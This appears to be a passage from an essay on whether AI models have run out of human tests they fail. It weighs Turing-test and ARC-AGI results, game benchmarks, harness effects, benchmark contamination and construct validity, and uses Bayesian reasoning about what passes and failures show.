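| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |

With a persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be human significantly more often than the real people were, and LLaMa about as often. With the basic prompt, both were judged human less often than the people. Bergen said the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do it. ELIZA's score is also a reason to doubt the interrogators' judgment, since nearly a quarter of them chose a very simple program over a person.

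A Finnish experiment partly answers Bergen's point about prompts. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as human players and had it write its own role prompt. Of 36 final judgements in May 2026, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided. The researchers had expected ChatGPT to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Judges who relied on slang and grammar did worse than chance, apparently because they assumed that a machine would write formally.

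Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges did not do significantly better than chance, which makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one. With 36 judges, the result is compatible with judges being right around two-thirds of the time, so it shows that the model is hard to spot in Finnish, but not that it's impossible. They also mention a test among rock climbers in which an LLM knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

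People do not pass these tests reliably either. In an earlier experiment with one partner at a time, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that interrogators judged real people to be human only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models held group discussions, and the participants still sometimes took models for people. So by November 2025 people no longer clearly beat machines at short written conversation, at least when someone had told the machine how to behave.

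### Coloured grids

The ARC puzzles have been the most important source of counterexamples, because Chollet designed them to test how well a system learns something new. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on that year's competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

A puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, simpler than most, the first pair starts with one blue cell and ends with a blue line running from that cell to the right-hand edge. The second pair shows the same thing with a red cell lower down. The test grid has a green cell and a yellow cell, so the answer has a green line and a yellow line. Solving it requires no factual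 knowledge, and memorising the answers to other puzzles doesn't help much if every rule is different.

Machines did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years after its release in 2019. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which recounts this history, says that LLMs that don't do this still did poorly on the puzzles in March 2026.

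ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle, so a typical puzzle took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, o3 scored 53.0 per cent on the first set of puzzles and 3.0 per cent on the second. The organisers treat any score under 5 per cent as noise.

More than 400 people tried the new puzzles, and the organisers say that people can solve all of them. This is true of people as a group, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the puzzles, reports that the average person scored 60 per cent and that about three-quarters of those who tried a given puzzle solved it. Kamradt gave the average as 66 per cent, but either score would fail a test that required 70 per cent.

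The best models were catching up quickly by the time the *Nature* essay appeared. ARC Prize reported that the winning entry in the 2025 competition, which limited how much computing power entrants could use, scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. Commercial models had no such limit, and in November 2025 Google announced a score of 45.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think. An updated version reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026. In about three months, the best model went from at least 15 points below the average person to at least 18 points above. ARC Prize suspects that developers had trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, which would affect what the score shows about the models, though they had still closed the gap.

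### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games. The screen has 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they wait for the player to move, so quick reactions don't help.

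The public game bp35 is a good example. The aim is to reach a pink object. The player's figure falls upwards and can move left or right, and the player can click on green blocks to remove them and open a path. The third level adds purple spikes that kill the figure, and orange blocks that vanish at one click and return at the next. The player can bring back an orange block as a ceiling to stop the figure before it rises into the spikes. The rules are not hard to understand once explained, but the player has to discover them by experiment.

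The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of moves the AI made and h is a human baseline, roughly the median for the first-time players who completed that level. If h is 10, a model that takes 20 moves gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first, and a model that completes only the first three can't get more than 40 per cent.

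The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each game for up to half an hour. It kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This rule guarantees that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, even if eight in ten failed each one. In fact, six or more people solved many of them. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. The estimate is plausible because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, though OpenAI has an interest in making the human standard look low.

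At first, models scored far below even that lower standard. When the organisers previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, Kamradt said that no AI in their internal tests had beaten a single level. The winner of a month-long preview competition scored 12.58 per cent on hidden games, using a small network, not an LLM, that learned by trial and error which moves would change the picture. At the full release in March 2026, the best LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored lower.

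That lead lasted less than six months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores are for a semi-private set of 55 games, which are harder than the public ones and which developers cannot practise on. Under the more favourable conditions and at its highest effort setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

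Astra was much more expensive than a person. Its two runs averaged about $475 and $340 a game over the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. This difference matters when choosing between Astra and a person for the work, but it has no bearing on whether Astra can do the task.

### How much the harness matters

Astra's two scores come from the same model run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what information a model receives and what is kept between moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. With the adapter and no extended reasoning, Astra scored 96.7 per cent,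 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had complained about this two months before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explained that the official harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

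In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) got the same model to perform much better with a harness built around pictures. They added one feature at a time, so their results show roughly how much each contributed on the 25 public games.

| What GPT-5.6 Sol had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| The official harness, with each screen as a grid of numbers | 13.3 |
| Pictures in place of the numbers | 47.3 |
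| More moves and more time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation, condensed when too long | 65.8 |
| Two files for its own notes | 70.1 |
| Every earlier picture, with the ability to zoom in | 94.1 |
| The exact colour of any cell | 99.0 |

The first step is less certain than the others because the official result came through a different connection to the model, but it still suggests that the original comparison with people was unfair. Human testers saw a picture, while the model got 4,096 numbers for every frame, and I doubt many people could play a game that way. But when Han and colleagues gave the model grids of numbers again and kept the rest of their harness, it did about as well, though it needed more than twice as many tokens. The numbers had mainly been a problem because they filled up the model's limited context window.

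ARC Prize reasonably argues for a minimal harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who prepare it for a particular test. It expects a real AGI to need no such help. In its own trials, a harness that researchers had designed around three of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game, but the model's score on bp35 stayed at zero. ARC Prize also excludes the public games from its official results, because developers can study them.

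With the harness by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 finally completed bp35, in 521 moves against a human baseline of 651. It completed all 25 public games with a perfect score and 57 per cent fewer moves than people. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been trained on those games, which came out before the model did. When they redrew the games in three dimensions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 84.1 and it made more than twice as many moves. This suggests that its skill depended partly on how the games looked, although nobody tested whether the change would slow people down too.

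I think the adapter result is the fairer of Astra's two scores to compare with people's, because it involves no advice about the games and a person playing them doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. The Standard result shows that an LLM still depends on the software around it to keep its reasoning between moves, which people do without help. Yet even 62.7 per cent is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and that estimate is probably too high, because it appears to come from the easier public games.

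TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a comparison that spread widely at the launch, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement for one summer.

### Phone games, mazes and tangled lines

ARC Prize chose its games to be hard for AI, so they don't show how well models play games in general. For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) took 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam, had an LLM write simplified versions, and recruited 106 people to play ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models played the same games, which paused every second to give the models time to process each step.

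The results date from February 2026, but they are probably the best evidence of how well models played ordinary games at the time of the *Nature* essay, because the models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, all released in 2025. On a scale where the median person scores 100 in each game, the best model averaged 8.5. This was a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. A model that equalled the median person on half the games and scored 1 on the rest would average only 10. Still, the models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and on most of the others they reached between a tenth and a third of the human score. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out how things behave.

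By October 2026 this gap may have closed as well. Han and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with their harness three times on the ten games that Ying and colleagues made public, and its average score in each run was between 120 and 149. But ten games are a small sample, the model could have seen them in training, and the human players had only two minutes with no pauses. The other 90 games remain private and would be a better test.

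The same harness also did better than a novice at GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. It completed about 63 per cent of the tasks. GameWorld is also a modest test of computer use, because the model works from screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. However, the novice was a single computer science student, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

Models still do worse than people on some simple visual puzzles. *BabyVision* (2026) contains 388 questions about pictures, of kinds that children aged 3 to 12 can answer with little or no use of language. They cover spotting differences, following a path, judging positions in space and recognising patterns. Han and colleagues used 39 of them, which involve finding the way through a maze or following one line through a tangle to its end. Adults with degrees get about 92 per cent of these right. GPT-5.6 Sol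 got 41 per cent when it answered from the picture alone, and 63 per cent when it could enlarge parts of the picture and read off exact colours.

Thirty-nine questions is not many, but people would get about 36 right and the model about 25, a gap that chance can't easily explain. The same model completed all of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It could work out the hidden rules of an unfamiliar game, yet it sometimes failed to trace a line that many schoolchildren could follow with a finger. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer and may do better.

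### Remembering for weeks and working with one's hands

All of these tests are short. A Turing test conversation lasts minutes, a session of ARC-AGI-3 games takes a person an hour and a half, and the longest of the Finnish games was over in 100 minutes. They therefore don't measure how people learn over weeks, as a new waiter does when getting to know the menu and the regular customers.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a small part of this in October 2025, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. Results from 2026 are more encouraging about memory within a single task. Access to earlier pictures raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 24 points, and the notes it made on one level helped it with the next. But the harness had stored the pictures perfectly, so the model only had to look them up. Looking things up is a good substitute for remembering where a door was ten minutes ago. It is much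 less clear whether it would also work for learning a trade, and a game that ends within an hour can't test that.

People also do many physical tasks that current AI mostly doesn't. An LLM can attempt them only by controlling a robot, so a failure may come from the robot's hands or cameras rather than the LLM. LeCun claims that robots fall far short of an untrained eight-year-old. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't contradict him, because the games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a handful of possible moves. ARC Prize itself says that they lack the complexity of the real world. Han and colleagues also leave physical environments to future work.

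As worded, Agüera y Arcas's premise isn't limited to tests of thinking that someone can take at a desk. He would have to limit it that way if he replied, as Chen and colleagues do, that general intelligence doesn't need a body.

### The premise in 2025 and in 2026

The table covers the tests with the clearest human comparisons. The two model columns are not always directly comparable, because some harnesses and question sets changed over time.

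| Test | People | Models by November 2025 | Models in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, three parties | 50% means a tie | 73% (GPT-4.5, March) | 59% (GPT-5, longer chats) | Jones and Bergen; Dolan |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average 60% or 66% | 3.0% (o3, May); 45.1% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, November) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February) | *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*; Scientific American; *ARC-AGI-2*; Google |
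| ARC-AGI-3 | At least 2 in 10 solved each game; average score about 48% | No level beaten in internal tests (July) | 0.50% (Opus 4.6, March); 62.7% or 99.9% (Astra, September) | *ARC-AGI-3*; OpenAI; Scientific American; ARC Prize |
| Adapted phone and computer games | Median 100 | – | 8.5 on 100 games (February); 120 to 149 on ten games (October) | Ying and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
| Mazes and tangled lines | 92% | – | 41%, or 63% with a visual harness (October) | Han and colleagues |
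| Storing new memories | Most adults can | 0 out of 10 (GPT-5, October) | – | Hendrycks and colleagues |

In November 2025, Agüera y Arcas was close to right about written tasks that take a few minutes. Models could already pass for people in conversation, and most of their remaining failures in text were problems of reliability, such as giving a firm answer on too little evidence. He was wrong about tasks that involve pictures or learning by doing. Models could not play the preview games of ARC-AGI-3, they played a large share of popular phone games very badly, and they could not remember what a user had told them the week before. These are separate weaknesses, and researchers could easily have written many tests for each.

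"Running out" can also mean that the supply of such tests is shrinking, and in that sense he was more perceptive than the scores of the time suggest. ARC-AGI-1 resisted AI for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for eleven months and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six. The puzzles' designers now seem to have some trouble thinking of the next one. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI can improve itself. Most people would struggle with the first and have never attempted the second, so ordinary people might not pass a benchmark of that kind.

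By late 2026, the premise is true or nearly true of short tasks in text, and of small games with fixed rules if the model has a suitable harness. In November 2025 a leading model could still fail at a phone game, but that is probably no longer so. The mazes and tangled lines suggest that the premise is not yet true of tasks with pictures, though that evidence is narrow and comes from a model that is no longer the best. There is too little evidence to say that the gap has closed for work that takes weeks to learn, and the premise is still plainly false for physical tasks.

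## What does it show when a machine passes a test made for people?

By late 2026, LLMs could pass most short written tests that people pass. Agüera y Arcas treats such results as evidence of intelligence, which assumes that the tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its designers say it measures. A driving test in an empty car park, for example, has low construct validity as a test of driving in traffic. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

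### Why an IQ score is informative

An IQ test covers a tiny part of what a person does with their mind, but it is useful because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and because the scores predict results at school and work. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. A psychologist can therefore learn something about a person's reasoning by testing only their vocabulary. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who beats 84 per cent of people on a vocabulary test will, on average, beat about 69 per cent on a reasoning test.

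The link between people's test scores and how they do at school and work is evidence that the tests measure more than skill at puzzles. Scores on different puzzles could rise and fall together even if the puzzles measured only that skill.

Both facts depend on who took the tests as well as on the questions. A candidate who had memorised the answer sheet would get a high IQ score, but it would predict nothing about their work, because psychologists learned what the scores predict by testing people who hadn't seen the answers. Anyone who gives the same questions to LLMs has to check again whether the scores correlate and what they predict.

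### A general factor in models' scores

Several researchers have checked whether models that score well on one test also tend to score well on others. They treat each model as a test-taker and apply factor analysis to the scores, as psychologists do with people's. Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this early on, with 29 models and 27 language tasks, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. They called these factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is the ability to predict text. Conway, one of the co-authors, also rejects the idea of a single general ability in people.

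Later analyses have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked at how the pattern changed as new models came out.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the variation in scores explained |
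|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one factor |

In another analysis, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores, though it finds signs of two smaller factors. In people, one factor usually explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a model's score on one benchmark predicts its score on another better than a person's score on one test predicts their score on another.

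There are other explanations for the general factor, however. The tests are often alike. Nine of the 12 that Ilić and Gignac used come from a single collection of exam-style questions, and none involves spatial reasoning. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the general factor. They also point out that a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less random error than a person's, which raises the correlations. They call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned.

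Model size could also make scores on all the tests rise together, if big models do better than small ones at everything. Burnell and colleagues found that size, on a logarithmic scale, correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, with most of the gain coming below about 10 billion parameters. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), size explains only 25 per cent of the general factor in their data, so it can't be the full explanation.

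Krakauer examined the effect of release date. Models from 2025 do better than models from 2023 at nearly everything, because developers had more chips and better methods. This makes scores on different benchmarks correlate, just as spelling would correlate with long jump among children aged five to fifteen, since older children are better at both. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share that one factor explained fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Even among models of the same age, those that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. This could still be a result of training. Developers use much of the same internet text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks, so a company with more money to spend on this will raise all its scores at once.

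Training can also weaken the link between abilities. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

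A more basic limitation is that factor analysis detects only differences between models. If every model scores zero on a test, that test correlates with nothing and drops out of the analysis. Models that all lacked lasting memory, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, could still show a very strong general factor on the other tests. So the general factor is decent evidence that a model that does well on some benchmarks will do well on similar ones, but it doesn't show that models have the same range of abilities as people.

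There is much less evidence about whether the scores predict anything outside the tests. Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Krakauer relate benchmark scores to one another and to a model's size or age, not to how well the model does a job. Psychologists gathered this evidence for people by comparing their test scores with their later results at school and work. Such comparisons take years, but Krakauer notes that AI benchmarks now last only months before models get nearly everything right and researchers replace them.

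### Right answers by another route

A model can also get the right answer by a method that would fail on the next problem. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for this using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles like those in ARC but simpler. Each puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Melanie Mitchell, whose group ran the study, also helped create the puzzles.

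The group gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. They then sorted the rules by hand into those the designers intended, those that fitted the examples in another way, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person gave that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. The models receive each colour as an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9, so Claude's rule works only if the middle colour happens to have the right digit. It did here, so Claude got the puzzle right.

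With access to programming tools, o3 answered 75.6 per cent of the puzzles correctly, compared with 73 per cent for people. Most of its correct answers came with the intended rule, but about 27 per cent came with an unintended or wrong one. That share was about the same for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. Some of the people's rules were too unclear to classify, and leaving these out raises their share to 9 per cent. With that adjustment, people gave the right answer with the intended rule on about 66 per cent of all the puzzles, and o3 did so on about 55 per cent.

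The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and so had no digits to mislead them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the digits would take the same shortcuts. The rule a model writes down may also not be the one it used. The answer matched the stated rule in more than 90 per cent of cases, which is reassuring, but a model could produce an answer first and then describe a rule that fits it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may take fewer shortcuts.

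*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) studies the same problem in a less artificial task. The researchers asked LLMs to judge the reliability and political leaning of 2,302 news outlets and compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check, two organisations that rate news sources. They wanted to know whether the models relied on principles similar to those of the two organisations or had strategies of their own. They also tested models that could look up more information before deciding.

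Agreement with the experts would not show how a model reached its verdict. It might have weighed an outlet's record of corrections and its use of sources, as a professional rater would. Or it might have learned from its training data that people tend to mention the outlet alongside words like "hoax", and that data might even have included the published rating. All of these lead to the same verdict on a famous outlet, but they can lead to different ones when an outlet is new or the evidence is thin. In those cases, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say, people often hold back, while models give a firm answer anyway.

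### Altered problems and training for the test

If a model has used a shortcut, a small change to the problem should expose it. In a simple letter-string analogy, "abc" changes to "abd", and the question is what "ijk" should change to. Most people say "ijl". An experimenter might alter the problem by supplying an alphabet in a new order. According to Beger and colleagues, a 2023 study found that GPT-3 did as well as people on the original kind of problem, but later studies found that both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on altered versions that gave people no extra trouble.

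Models may do better on familiar versions because of contamination, which means that their training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. Developers can also train a model on many similar questions without including any from the test itself. This is legal and often useful, as it is for a pupil to practise on old exam papers, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how well the model handles anything new.

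Mitchell's group checked for this in GPT-5.2, using the published puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, and changed nothing else. The digits only label colours, so the puzzles and their solutions stayed the same. They ran each version twice.

| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
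| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

On average, GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on the first set and 8 on the second, where the drop was a third of its score. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. This is the most likely explanation, but they call the experiment preliminary, and the experiment does not show whether the model had seen these particular puzzles. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for an LLM to read, for reasons unrelated to ARC. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols it had probably never seen used that way, so familiarity with the digits explains less than half of its success.

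Writing new problems is a more thorough check. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, and reviewed the puzzles by hand. They tested eight models that anyone can download, which averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC, public since 2023, and 31 per cent on the new puzzles. Contamination may explain part of this drop, and Mondorf and colleagues say they can't rule it out. But the new puzzles may also be harder. Those about counting, for example, require a more complicated answer than the originals did. Without scores from people on both sets, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

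Each new puzzle comes with ten test grids instead of the usual one to three, so a shortcut that happens to work on some grids is less likely to work on all of them. The best of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. It is unclear whether people would do better, because nobody has measured how often they get all ten right. Someone who got 73 per cent of grids right, as people did on the original puzzles, and whose mistakes were scattered at random, would get all ten right in only about 4 per cent of puzzles. But people's mistakes probably aren't random, since someone who has understood a rule will usually apply it correctly.

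Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network with only 18 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Qwen3.5-27B, on nothing but examples from the new puzzles. It got 18 per cent of the test grids right with three examples of each puzzle, and 77 per cent with 24. With 24 examples, it also solved all ten grids in 58 per cent of the puzzles and beat every LLM in the study, though the LLMs had only three examples of each puzzle. This shows that a system with no general intelligence can do very well on a test of abstract reasoning if it has enough practice on the same puzzles. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends building systems like this on purpose. If a system that plainly lacks an ability can match a benchmark result, the result alone can't show that another system has it.

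### How much a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much one should learn from a test. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose that before the test one thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has general intelligence, and that 90 per cent of systems with general intelligence would pass, along with 30 per cent of those without it. Out of 100 such systems, 20 have general intelligence and 18 of them pass. Of the other 80, 24 pass. So 18 of the 42 systems that pass have general intelligence:

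P(general intelligence | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

The pass has roughly doubled the probability. Now suppose developers have trained their systems for this test, so that 80 per cent of those without general intelligence also pass. That makes 64 passes among the 80, and the probability becomes 18/82, or about 22 per cent. Systems with general intelligence do as well as before, but a pass now provides almost no evidence of it.

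The result also depends on the starting probability. With the untrained figures, a starting probability of 5 per cent should rise to 14 per cent, and one of 50 per cent should rise to 75 per cent. This is one reason why Chen and colleagues can find the evidence clear while others who look at the same results do not. Tim Maudlin's point about imitation fruit is also a reason to expect more passes from systems without general intelligence.

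Chen and colleagues rely on many varied tests instead of one, which strengthens their argument if each test is independent evidence. With the untrained figures, five independent passes raise the probability that a system has general intelligence from 20 to 98 per cent. If developers have trained for every test, five passes raise it only to 31 per cent. And if whatever lets a system without general intelligence pass one test lets it pass all five, the five passes count as one and raise the probability only to 43 per cent, even with the untrained figures.

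How independent the tests are therefore matters more than how many there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* notes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, so a long list of good results on them is weaker evidence than it looks. Together, a computer-checked proof, a win at an unfamiliar game and a month of competent office work would be stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of a single shortcut that would produce all three.

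### What a failure shows

A machine can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its use on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is confused by a question's wording and so fails a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs. Similarly, an LLM may be unable to reply in the required format even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. People also often get instructions and practice rounds that models do not.

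Mitchell's group found a clear case of this. When they marked Claude Sonnet 4 strictly, it got 60 per cent of the ConceptARC puzzles right without tools. When they also accepted correct grids with stray brackets or commas, its score rose to 72.5 per cent, about the same as people's. The other models in the main comparison gained little, so formatting explained few of their errors.

They found a bigger effect when they gave the models pictures instead of digits. Gemini's score with tools fell to 5.8 per cent, but it stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent of the puzzles, four times as many as it solved. It often misread the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. The scores therefore overstated how well the models understood the puzzles when they were given digits, and understated it when they were given pictures.

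Some failures have even less to do with reasoning. An LLM receives text as tokens, which may not separate the letters of a word, so it can fail spelling questions that a child finds easy. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which defends LLMs against arguments that they have no minds, uses this kind of failure to argue that an isolated mistake rarely rules out an ability.

In the invented example, a failure would lower the probability of general intelligence from 20 to about 3 per cent, because few systems with general intelligence would fail the test. If an awkward format made 40 per cent of them fail, the probability would fall only to 12.5 per cent. So a critic who cites a failure has to rule out a problem with the format, just as someone who cites a pass has to rule out a shortcut.

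People also take shortcuts and make mistakes. They got 27 per cent of the ConceptARC puzzles wrong, and gave the wrong rule for some of those they got right. Pupils cram for exams and forget the material a week later. It would be unreasonable to deny that LLMs have general intelligence just because they sometimes do the same. It matters more how often they do it and whether they can manage without the shortcut. *Just aware enough* (2026) quotes a useful definition: a model has an ability if, in suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and if its success does not come from memorising answers or gaming the test. On that definition, a single mistake or success isn't enough to show whether a model has an ability.

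A model's internal activity could help to show whether it solved a puzzle through ability or luck. Mondorf and colleagues recorded this activity in Qwen3.5-27B just after it had processed the examples for each puzzle. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to produce similar activity. In 73 per cent of comparisons, the activity for a puzzle was closer to that for another puzzle with the same operation than to that for one with a different operation, where chance would give 50 per cent. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still nearly 72 per cent. The activity therefore reflected something more abstract than the look of the grids, though the researchers have not shown that the model uses this information to work out its answers.

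### Moving the goalposts

People who think LLMs are intelligent often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by saying that a task requires intelligence, then denying this once a machine does the task. Chess is the usual example, and the same has since happened with conversation and the ARC puzzles.

Critics answer that each test was only a proxy for an ability that is hard to observe directly. Chess was a reasonable proxy because people who play at championship level can also do many other things. Deep Blue played at that level but could do almost nothing else, which showed that chess was a worse proxy than people had thought. Changing one's mind about a test for this reason is no more dishonest than a doctor ceasing to rely on a symptom that turns out to have several causes. It is also reasonable to ask for more once developers have started to train for a test, because the same score is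 then weaker evidence.

But this defence works only for critics who treated the test as a proxy from the start, not for those who said that passing would be enough. ARC is a mixed case. Chollet wrote in 2019 that it could measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". When an early version of o3 scored 88 per cent in 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough, and ARC Prize went on to release two harder sets. Someone who had taken the 2019 claim literally could feel cheated. But Chollet had also argued in 2019 that a score means little without knowing how much practice went into it, and Mitchell's group now raises the same objection. Kamradt's standard is that AGI arrives when nobody can find problems that are easy for people and hard for AI. It openly allows for new tests, so adding them doesn't change the standard, but one odd weakness could keep AI from meeting it indefinitely.

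Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the reverse charge against Chen and colleagues. Both sides could avoid such charges by saying in advance which results would change their minds, and how training for the test would affect that. If a critic can't name any such result, no test could answer their objection.

### Which tests get written

The tests in use at any time are also a biased sample. When models pass a benchmark, researchers stop using it, because it no longer separates good models from better ones, and look for tasks on which machines still fail. ARC Prize does this openly. Looking for failures is a sensible way to find out what models lack, but a poor way to estimate how much they lack.

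Suppose there are 1,000 possible tests that most people pass, and a model passes 950 of them. Researchers publish 50 tests, and because they want difficult ones, 40 come from the 50 that the model fails. The model then fails 80 per cent of the published tests, but only 5 per cent of all the tests that most people pass. Anyone who judged LLMs by the latest benchmarks alone would underestimate them in this way.

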